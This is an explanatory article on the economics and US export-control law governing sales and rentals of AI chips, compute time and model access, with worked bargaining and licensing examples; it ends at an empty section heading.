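# Voluntary market transfer of controlled AI compute and model access

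## What is being transferred and who controls it

Voluntary market transfer of AI compute and model access is the sale, lease or licensing of scarce AI resources between parties who are free to refuse. Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which customers usually rent by the hour. Model access is the ability to use a trained AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. A few companies hold most of the chips and the strongest models, and law and company policy limit who may use them. Whether others can gain access by bargaining depends partly on exactly what the buyer gets.

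### Four things that change hands

A buyer can acquire the chips themselves. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD sell to equipment makers such as Dell, which build the chips into servers for data-centre operators, according to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*. The largest operators, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers. The buyer owns the hardware and decides what runs on it.

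Most users rent time on AI chips rather than own them. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that Nvidia makes.) A chip running round the clock supplies about 730 GPU-hours a month, which is also the size of the compute futures contract planned by the exchange operator CME, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Users' needs differ enormously. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes a startup that wanted 120 GPUs for a two-month training run, or about 175,000 GPU-hours, and could not find a suitable contract. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million chips at the end of 2025, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the industry's yardstick. That is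 about 1.3 billion GPU-hours a month.

A customer can also buy access to a model instead of chips. The customer sends a request over the internet to the model, which stays on its owner's servers, and the owner runs the request and returns the result. The customer pays by the token, which is a word or part of one.

The last possibility is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which often fill tens to hundreds of gigabytes. Whoever has the weights can run the model on other chips, alter it, or pass it on.

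Buying a chip transfers ownership. Renting compute by the hour or paying for a model call transfers only an access right, which is permission to use a given amount of compute or a given model. A licensed copy of a model falls between the two, because the recipient formally has only permission to use the model but in practice holds a copy of it.

### Compute runs out, models fill up

Compute is what economists call a rival good, because a GPU-hour that a university uses for a simulation is no longer available to a bank. It is also excludable, since whoever possesses a chip can keep others off it, most simply by disconnecting it. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), these properties distinguish compute from data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost after publication.

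Compute is also perishable. Nobody can store an hour of chip time (Zhu 2026, *Spot Markets for AI Inference*), so an unused hour earns nothing. A holder with idle chips therefore has reason to accept almost any price above the cost of running them. A holder with busy chips has to give up its own work or another customer to make the sale.

A provider loads a copy of the model's weights onto a set of chips. This copy, called a replica, handles many requests at once, and each pass through the weights adds one token to every answer in the batch. Zhu explains that a larger batch produces more tokens in total but slows the output for each user, and that the chips' memory limits the batch size.

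Suppose, for illustration, that a replica occupies eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each, or $24 in total, and can serve 200 people at a tolerable speed. The hardware costs $1.20 per user per hour with 20 users and 12 cents with 200. A 150th user adds almost nothing to the provider's bill, but a 201st requires a second replica at another $24 an hour. Refusing a customer below the limit therefore saves the provider almost no money, so a provider that still refuses must have another reason, such as its pricing strategy or fear of misuse. At the limit, serving more model calls takes GPU-hours that could go to other uses.

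Loading weights takes too long to keep up with a surge in demand, so providers have to build for the busiest hour and run below their capacity limit for much of the day. Zhu studied 30 days of traffic on a public marketplace for inference (the running of trained models), where the busiest hour of the day carried 2.6 times the volume of the quietest, and calculated that a fleet built for that peak would be 69% busy on average. Providers also sometimes run short of capacity. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, in the spring of 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, had frequent outages and began to meter its users at peak hours, and OpenAI scrapped its video app Sora partly to free computing power.

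Transferring a copy of the weights uses none of the holder's compute, because the buyer supplies the chips, but the holder loses control of the copy. The buyer can use it to serve the holder's own customers, and no one can reliably recall it or even find out where it is running, because a single copy needs relatively little compute. A developer selling its best model this way would want a price that covers every later sale the copy might displace, whereas the price of a GPU-hour has to cover only that hour. Still, a copy alone does not reach many people. A company's compute determines how many replicas it can run and how fast, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains, so anyone who obtains weights soon needs GPU-hours as well.

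### Law, policy and ownership

Three different obstacles can stand between a willing user and any of these things.

One kind of control is legal restriction, in which a government forbids a transfer or requires the parties to get permission first. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences to export advanced chips to certain foreign users. Under the rule that BIS (2026) issued on 15 November, it also decides on licences for some remote use of those chips. A seller cannot lawfully supply a buyer who lacks a required licence, whatever price the buyer offers.

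The holder's own policy is a softer barrier than the law, because a company can change it quickly and may do so for a good enough offer. A company may decline a sale that the law allows, or attach conditions to it. In 2026 Meta debated whether to supply chips to its rival Anthropic and decided against it for the time being, according to Hindustan Times. Model developers constantly make smaller decisions of this kind through price tiers, caps on the number of requests and rules on acceptable use. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), an essay on the physics and economics of AI, argues that these platforms, rather than markets or governments, currently decide who gets access. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download.

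Ownership of compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figure covers chips from five manufacturers and converts them by their peak speed on one type of arithmetic, so it is a fair guide to who has the hardware but a rougher one to what the hardware can do. Although concentration does not itself forbid transfers, it leaves buyers with few suppliers, so sellers can set hard terms. In October 2026, cloud providers were asking for multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% paid in advance, and sometimes for a guarantor.

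Ownership of compute, however, is a poor guide to who uses it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, but its median estimates rank them first and third in compute among the five leading labs at the end of 2025. They rent the hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Very large companies therefore already transfer compute to one another voluntarily on a vast scale. The open question is how far this extends to smaller firms, universities, foreign buyers and direct competitors, and whether it extends to the models.

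### Who takes part

The holder is the company that owns or controls the restricted compute or model, and the buyer is the party that wants to use it. One firm is often both. Anthropic, for example, buys computing time, some of it from SpaceX under a lease announced in May 2026, and holds Claude, which others want to use. Buyers can also become sellers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* is about AI startups that may have rented more servers than they can use.

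Buyers and sellers often deal through an intermediary. Compute varies by chip, server, location and length of contract, so matching them takes work, much of it done by informal brokers who advertise over WhatsApp and Telegram. Some arrangements are more orderly. San Francisco Compute inspects data centres and rents out their capacity, and the startup investor Y Combinator set up a shared cluster for its companies after the failed search for 120 GPUs. Cloud companies are intermediaries in another sense, because they stand between the chips and the people using them. They can measure how much each customer uses, so they are useful to the last party, the licensing authority, which has no stake in the price but can stop the deal.

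### A trade in numbers

Suppose a holder would earn 40 units of currency by using a block of compute itself, and a buyer would earn 70 with it. These figures are their reservation prices, the lowest price the holder will accept and the highest the buyer will pay. Both gain at any price between 40 and 70. At 55 each gains 15, while at 45 the holder gains 5 and the buyer 25. The total gain is 30 either way, because the price only determines how they split it.

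Suppose the buyer uses the chips in a way that does damage worth 50 to people outside the deal, for example by running a fraud operation. This damage is an externality, an effect on someone who is not party to a sale. The holder and buyer still share their gain of 30, and neither has a financial reason to stop, but the world as a whole is worse off by 20.

Not every harm outweighs the gain from a sale. If the damage had been 20, the sale would still have produced a net gain of 10, which a ban would have prevented. In theory, a charge equal to the damage would stop the first sale and allow the second. A buyer who must pay a charge of 50 can offer the holder no more than 20, so the sale fails, but with a charge of 20 the buyer can offer 50, and the sale goes through. However, somebody has to know the size of the damage beforehand, and nobody knows it with any precision for the misuse of a powerful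 model.

The outsiders would lose 50 from the deal, and the holder and buyer would need only a little over 30 to call it off, so there is room for a bargain. The economist Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the efficient outcome no matter who held the rights at the start. But victims of fraud do not know who they are until it has happened, so they cannot bargain beforehand. According to *Photons = Tokens*, bargaining costs are substantial throughout the AI industry, so the initial distribution of access affects how much good the resource does as well as who benefits from it.

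### Two alternatives

In a voluntary market, the holder and the buyer decide on the transfer. Under state-led allocation, the government decides, by assigning compute, subsidising it or providing its own. Public programmes in the United States and Europe already do this on a large scale, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though their users do not govern them. Under compulsory access, the holder remains private but must by law supply others, on terms that a public authority sets or reviews. Governments have regulated electricity grids and telephone networks this way, requiring them to serve all customers at regulated rates.

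In the example, a regulator might order the holder to sell its block for 30. The buyer gains 40 and the holder loses 10, so the total gain is still 30. Any loss in total value would come later, when the holder decides whether to build another block.

### What working would mean

People who ask whether such a market works may mean any of four things. The usual economic test is whether access goes to whoever values it most, measured by willingness to pay, and the sale at 55 passes it. A second test is whether access reaches those who need it. A third party, such as a medical research group, might have a project worth 120, nearly all of it to future patients, but a budget of only 30. It cannot meet the holder's reservation price, so the block goes to the buyer willing to pay 70. *Photons = Tokens* makes the same point by contrasting a question about antibiotic resistance, which earns the person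 asking it nothing, with one about advertising clicks, which earns money immediately. Purchasing power and need often coincide, but bids don't show when they differ.

The sale must also leave outsiders unharmed, or at least do more good than it does them harm. Access also depends on constant investment, because chips wear out and newer ones overtake them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that hyperscalers were on course for $770 billion of capital spending in 2026. That money comes from companies that expect to use the capacity or sell it at a profit. These tests conflict. A low regulated price helps the research group today but may shrink the supply it depends on in five years, while a high price pays for new data centres but keeps the group from using them.

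### Supply at the end of 2026

Compute was very scarce for most of 2026, but by December the scarcity had become uneven. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew 48% in the quarter to September while capacity it had arranged to rent from others was delayed, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*. The yearly rental rate for an H100 had risen 60% in the twelve months to October, but some multiyear rates for newer chips then fell by 30 to 40% within a few weeks. At one trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants had come to sell and 23% to buy, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. The surplus appears to be mostly in small lots, since Musk maintains that prices for the large clusters used in training are still rising. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) attributes the fall partly to more expensive financing and partly to the new American export rule, which left more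 chips on the US market than it could quickly absorb.

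## How export rules decide which sales are allowed

The US rule that left more chips on the domestic market in November 2026 is the latest addition to export controls that began in October 2022. The controls first covered chip shipments and now also cover some of what operators do with chips they already have.

### From agreement to licence

Suppose a seller in the United States agrees to supply 1,000 AI chips to a data-centre company in Thailand. The seller first classifies the chips. American export regulations control advanced chips, and the servers that contain them, by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. A controlled chip stays controlled after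 a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026), so assembling the server abroad does not remove the need for a licence.

The seller then checks where the chips are going and who is buying them. A sale to an ordinary customer in Germany needs no licence, while a sale to Thailand usually has needed one since November 2026. The seller also needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even when the chips are going to a subsidiary in Ireland. Katten's law firm briefing *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The seller must also consider how the chips will be used, because military work, weapons development and now some forms of remote access have their own licence requirements.

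If a sale needs a licence under any of these checks, the seller applies to BIS. BIS reviews some kinds of sale under a presumption of denial, meaning it expects to refuse, and decides others case by case. A licence covers a particular item going to a particular user and place for a particular use, as described in the application.

The review policy affects trade even before BIS decides anything, because it changes whether companies apply. In the earlier example, the holder and the buyer stood to gain 30 between them. Suppose that applying costs them 10 in legal fees and delay. With a 60% chance of approval, their expected gain before that cost is 18, so they apply. With a 20% chance it is only 6, so they don't. When BIS eased its policy on some exports to China in January 2026, it forecast 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face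 a presumption of denial (Federal Register, 2026).

### The rental gap and the AI Diffusion Rule

For several years Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could, it seemed, rent them in other countries. In October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. It did not specify whether the ban covered exports to a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary in the National Law Review. Operators there were building data centres partly to serve China.

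Older BIS guidance also favored operators. It told companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider does not ship the user any goods, software or technology. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes this guidance as widely cited.

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and put export controls on the weights of certain AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The replacement it promised took eighteen months to arrive.

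In the meantime, sellers had to work out which parts of the older controls still applied. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would enforce licence requirements on chips for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

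The remote-access rule of November 2026 formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. It also ended a scheme that let operators of trusted data centres get approval in advance. But BIS kept the provision that extends American export controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

### The 12 million TPP trigger

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing access to or for companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another restricted country.

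The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals 750 H100s, at 16,000 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number for the H200, a later chip with more memory. Running all month, 750 chips supply about 550,000 GPU-hours. For a chip with twice the TPP, the limit would be 375. The limit applies only to chips that restricted companies can access, so a data centre with 20,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company stays under it.

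An operator cannot always stay under the limit by spreading a customer's compute over several buildings. BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and balance workloads as one system, even if their only connection is digital. If a Chinese customer has 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another, and the operator runs the two as one system, the total is 900 chips, or 14.4 million TPP. If the sites are separate, neither reaches the limit. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, therefore advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest.

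The restriction also covers indirect access through an intermediary, and it extends to the customer's own customers. Suppose a Singaporean startup with no Chinese owner rents 1,000 H100s in Japan and uses them to train a model for a Chinese bank, or to run one that the bank uses. The arrangement needs a licence because the compute is being used for a Chinese company.

Suppliers therefore have to learn about the customers of the data centres they supply. BIS expects an exporter to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. An exporter that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will require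 authorisation.

The rule exempts compute that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products for an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates any new text, images or software does not qualify. The exemption is uncertain because, as Katten points out, the introduction to the rule gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence, although the rule itself exempts them.

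Under an additional rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent. For those exempt sales, the exporter reports the chips, quantities and parties each month. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the five countries as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold lawfully to a buyer there may end up with someone who could not lawfully have bought them. BIS can add countries to the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals in which every party has prior approval.

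In these five countries, whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the operator's nationality, but the 12 million TPP limit applies to every operator. An American cloud company can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, unless the data centre will supply a Chinese company with 1,000 H100s. This favours American clouds in Southeast Asia, because a local rival needs a licence to buy the same chips for the same ordinary customers.

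### Chips that are already installed

Earlier export controls applied mainly at the time of shipment. Under the new rule, a licence requirement can arise years after shipment, even if the chips have not moved since.

Suppose a Japanese operator bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 and rented them all to Japanese companies. It needed no licence. In 2027 a customer leaves, and the operator offers 1,000 of the idle chips to the Singapore branch of a Chinese internet company. Those chips total 16 million TPP, so the operator needs authorisation from BIS, even if it bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export. BIS classes the change of use as an "in-country transfer", a term that normally describes goods changing hands within a foreign country. The operator can rent out up to 750 chips, or 12 million TPP, without authorisation.

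Operators already over the limit when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a data-centre company, because it will need replacement chips within a few years and nearly all the good ones are subject to American rules.

The restriction makes spare capacity harder to pass on. When an AI startup sublets servers it does not need, the operator gains a user it has never checked, and that user may have customers of its own. Katten warns that an opaque reseller or broker can trigger the licence requirement even at a site in an allied country. It advises operators to prohibit resale to restricted companies in their contracts, track how much compute each customer group uses, and keep the right to audit and cut off customers. Large clouds already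 have the staff and metering for this, while informal brokers are poorly placed to do any of it. Two European companies can still sublet to each other without a licence, but someone now has to show that both are European.

### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS says it treats rented and purchased chips alike because a company can train an advanced model equally well on either, and the government fears that such models could help develop weapons, plan cyberattacks or spread disinformation. If the rules covered only sales, a Chinese company barred from buying chips could rent them in Malaysia instead. The rapid growth of chip imports into Southeast Asia suggests that many companies did this, so the government has a strong case on this point.

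The rule's legal basis is weaker. WilmerHale notes that BIS had advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the bill. Congress has not passed it, so BIS has instead based the rule on its existing power over exports and transfers of goods. That is why it has to class a change of customer as a transfer. A court might accept that export controls can cover a data centre's use of controlled hardware, or it might find that BIS is in effect regulating a service.

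BIS also maintains that much of this business was already illegal, because the 2023 wording required a licence where a restricted company bought the chips or was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's compute. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. An operator that relied on the older advice about computing services must now either report deployments it thought were lawful or risk BIS discovering them.

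Another complaint is about who wrote the rule. BIS announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule has the same legal force whoever drafted it, but BIS, which has to interpret it and rule on applications, may not have wanted it.

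The size of the limit is open to dispute. WilmerHale considers it notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was more than 2,000 times the limit, so a customer with 751 chips has far less than the leading developers. But a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 without anyone needing a licence, and a higher limit would let it rent more from each. To make evasion slower and more awkward, BIS has accepted that many harmless rentals will require paperwork.

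Nobody yet knows how much trade the rule will stop. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. They could both be right if Jefferies counted only the lost sales and Kress also counted the sales that would replace them. In that case, the rule would mainly hurt data centres in Asia and their customers, while buyers elsewhere would get their chips sooner.

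### The H200 and the 25% charge

Direct sales to China follow separate rules, which the United States loosened in January 2026 for chips that are good but no longer the best. BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

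The licence conditions regulate these sales in detail. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The total TPP of a given chip exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. For example, if American customers have received a million H200s, China and Macau together can receive at most 500,000. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment before it leaves the country.

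Other conditions concern what happens after delivery. The exporter must describe how the buyer will screen its users, and must give BIS a list of the remote users the buyer intends to serve in or from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. This gives the US government some say over who receives a Chinese company's own models.

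The government also charges for some of the sales it allows. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain weaker chips, including Nvidia's H20, to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported later that month that Nvidia had made no such sales in its latest quarter and that the government had not published a regulation to put the charge into effect. For the H200, the government charges 25% through an import tariff instead. The January rule contains no revenue share, but the licences require an inspection in the United States, and chips made abroad owe the tariff when they enter the country for it, as Nvidia (2026) explained in its report for the quarter to July.

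The charge is legally a tax on imports, but it resembles an export tax in its effects, since it falls on goods that enter the US only to be re-exported. The import route is attractive because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia reported that it could not pass any of the tariff on to its customers. At its company-wide gross margin of 75% that quarter, a chip that sells for 100 costs about 25 to supply. If customs values the chip at its sale price, the tariff takes another 25 and Nvidia keeps 50. The sale is still very profitable, but Nvidia would earn 25 more by selling the same chip at the same price to a buyer whose purchase avoids the tariff.

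The charge does not work much like a price for permission to export, because paying it does not improve a company's chance of getting a licence. A seller must first meet every other condition, and no payment will obtain a licence for a Blackwell chip. The charge also does not vary with risk, as a tax on harm to outsiders would. Sales to a hospital and to a cyber-weapons contractor would incur the same 25%, and BIS relies on its checks to tell the buyers apart. The original 15% plan was closer to a price, since the companies were to hand over part of their proceeds in return for being allowed to sell. The later charge somewhat resembles that bargain, because Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, negotiated the arrangement with President Trump, but in form and effect it is a tax on sales that still need separate approval.

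US approval led to few sales at first. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, shipments of these chips to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, and Nvidia had already taken a $0.4 billion charge for unwanted H200 stock and orders. The Chinese government was restricting purchases. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government wanted its technology companies to use domestic processors.

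In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, sales of licensed chips from the H200's generation rose to $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. If the tariff applied to the full amount, the government collected about $600 million. On 17 November, Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* links the decision to the scrutiny that followed when Huang resigned the week before over a relationship with a woman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. The case-by-case path remains in the regulations, so Nvidia or another company could still apply.

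Many of the chips never reached their users. According to sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing's approval. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because even if all of the $2.4 billion had been for those chips, they would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of what such a chip sells for. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or they arrived by other routes, or the estimate is too high.

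Chinese demand for H200 chips was strong. At the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. The seller had stock, but could not sell it to these buyers through ordinary channels without the agreement of two governments. Intermediaries kept the difference between the official and unofficial prices.

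### Permission to use a model

The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule removed the only American export classification written specifically for model weights. Restrictions on models now come mostly through rules on hardware. For example, the H200 licence terms restrict passing on weights, and the Singaporean startup needs a licence to serve a Chinese bank from rented chips. The 12 million TPP limit covers chips in foreign data centres, so it does not apply to a developer with its own chips in the United States. For such a developer, its own screening of users usually matters more than export law.

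Governments can still intervene in access to a particular model. In June 2026 a US directive on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, led to a suspension of access. More than 100 named organisations then received clearance to use the models, and general access later returned. While such a list is in force, access depends on who the customer is, as it does under an export licence. Unlisted organisations cannot get access by offering a higher price, or buy it from those on the list. A chip buyer whose licence lapses still has its servers, but a model's customers lose the use of it when access is suspended.

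### What the buyer holds

A Chinese company approved to buy H200s cannot freely resell them. The case-by-case path covers only exports from the United States to the user named in the licence. To sell the chips to another company in China, that user needs a new licence, and BIS still presumes denial for that kind of transfer. Suppose the first buyer's project fails and the chips are now worth 20 to it, while a second company, which also has American approval for its own purchases, would pay 80. The resale would create a gain of 60, but the chips will probably stay with the first buyer.

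Permission to sell can also end when policy changes. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence, and it can impose a new requirement on a company by notifying it. It can also interrupt the H200 path by withdrawing its approval of a testing laboratory, which it may do at any time and for any reason. Data centres that had served Chinese customers for years received 90 days' notice that they needed a licence to continue.

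Buyers have reason to pay less for access they cannot sublet. A company that rents chips for three years but expects to need them for only two would normally sublet them in the last year. If it can recover half the rent, that year costs it half as much. If the contract or the law prevents subletting, it pays a full year's rent for chips it does not use, so it will offer less at the start, sign for a shorter period or not sign. Permits designed for resale would avoid some of this loss, but BIS's licences are meant to let the government know who is using the chips, and every unrestricted resale would make that harder.

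## Why holders sell or refuse to sell

Even where the law allows a sale, the holder must be willing to sell. A seller may give up anything from a few hours on idle chips to its lead over its closest competitor, so the lowest price it will accept varies just as widely.

### The value of the holder's own use

A leading AI developer can use its chips to serve customers, train a stronger model or make its models safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) analyses how these uses compete for the same chips. It quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity.

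Suppose a developer has four equal blocks of compute whose best uses are worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to it. If it sells one block, it gives up the use worth 40, so its reservation price for that block is 40. Its reservation price is 60 for a second block and 80 for a third. A buyer offering 70 per block can therefore get two blocks but not three. If a surge of customers then makes every block worth 100 to the developer, it won't sell any at 70.

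Companies that both rent out compute and sell their own AI products make this comparison regularly. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Microsoft was giving chips to Copilot, its AI assistant, ahead of customers of its Azure cloud. A month earlier, Microsoft had turned to Amazon for extra capacity for GitHub, its software-development site, because GitHub was growing too fast for Azure, according to *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* (Hale, 2026). A company can also lose staff when it is short of compute internally. According to Hindustan Times, the AI researcher Noam Shazeer told a team at Google that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

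### Selling to a competitor

A sale to a competitor can also cost the holder some of its customers. Suppose a developer sells an AI service, and a second company could sell a similar service only if it had access to the developer's model. Each unit of service costs 20 to supply. The price a firm can charge falls as it sells more, and also as its competitor sells more:

p₁ = 100 − q₁ − g × q₂

Here p₁ is the first firm's price, and q₁ and q₂ are the quantities the two firms sell. The second firm's price follows the same rule with the quantities swapped. The number g measures how closely the services compete. At g = 0 they have separate customers, and at g = 1 customers treat them as identical.

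On its own, the developer earns (80 − q) on each of q units. Its profit is highest, at 1,600, when it sells 40 units at a price of 60. If it sells access, each firm's most profitable quantity is (80 − g × the other's quantity) ÷ 2. Both therefore sell 80 ÷ (2 + g) units, and each earns the square of that number.

At g = 0.5, each firm sells 32 units and earns 1,024. The developer loses 576 by letting the competitor in, and the competitor gains 1,024, so any fixed fee between 576 and 1,024 leaves both better off. Total profit rises from 1,600 to 2,048 because the competitor's service attracts some new customers. At g = 1, the competitor attracts few new customers and pushes down the price. Each firm earns 711, so the developer needs at least 889 to agree, more than the 711 the competitor can pay.

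| g | Each firm's profit after the sale | Lowest fee the holder accepts | Highest fee the buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 0.25 | 1,264 | 336 | 1,264 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 576 | 1,024 |
| 0.75 | 846 | 754 | 846 |
| 1 | 711 | 889 | 711 |

A fee can benefit both firms only if they together earn at least the 1,600 that the developer earned alone. That requires 2 × (80 ÷ (2 + g))² to be at least 1,600, so g can be no higher than 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. If g is higher, the developer refuses every fee that the buyer can afford.

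The refusal costs customers more than it saves the firms. At g = 1, a sale would cut the price from 60 to about 47 and raise the quantity from 40 to 53. Customers would gain 622 and the firms together would lose 178, a net gain to society of 444. But customers take no part in the negotiation and pay none of the fee.

### Charging by the unit

The fee in this example is a lump sum, so the competitor pays nothing extra for each additional customer it wins. A royalty, a charge on every unit sold, makes the competitor more cautious. *Patent Strength and Optimal Two-Part Tariff Licensing with a Potential Rival* (Kitagawa, Masuda and Umezawa, 2014) solves the same model for the best combination of a royalty and a fixed fee.

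At g = 0.9, a lump sum cannot work because the two firms together would earn only 1,522, less than the 1,600 the developer earns by refusing. In Kitagawa and colleagues' solution, the best contract has a royalty of 27.7 per unit and a fixed fee of 104. The competitor then sells about 10 units, instead of 28 under a lump sum, and the developer sells 35. The developer earns 1,254 from its own customers, 283 in royalties and the fee of 104. The total is 1,641, or 41 more than it earns by refusing. The competitor just breaks even, although with some bargaining power it could get part of the 41.

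Such a contract exists for every g below 1. When g is 1, the best royalty is so high that the competitor would sell nothing, so the developer does not offer the contract.

Most licences include a royalty. A 1984 survey of American companies, cited by Kitagawa and colleagues, found that 46% of licensing contracts combined a down payment with a royalty, 39% used only a royalty and 13% used only a fixed fee. Charging per token for model calls works similarly, because the buyer's bill grows with its sales. A holder that hands over a copy of the weights cannot easily collect a royalty, because it cannot readily see how much the buyer uses the model. This is one reason a developer might sell a competitor calls to its best model but refuse to sell a copy of the weights.

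Whether a holder sells also depends on how much the sale helps the buyer. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, studied two competing firms that can license an innovation for a fixed fee. They found that firms will not license major innovations, but that equally efficient firms will tend to license minor ones.

When services are identical (g = 1) and the competitor is already in the market, the developer will sell model access to a competitor that is nearly as good as it is and refuse one that is far behind. Suppose the competitor's own model costs 30 per unit to run, against 20 for the developer's. The developer earns 900 and the competitor 400. If the competitor gets the better model, each earns 711 before any fee, so the developer loses 189 and the competitor gains 311. A fee of 250 suits both. If the competitor's own model instead costs 55 per unit, the developer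 earns 1,469 and the competitor 11. Access to the better model would then cost the developer 758 and bring the competitor only 700, so no fee would suit both.

### Refusing rivals or serving them badly

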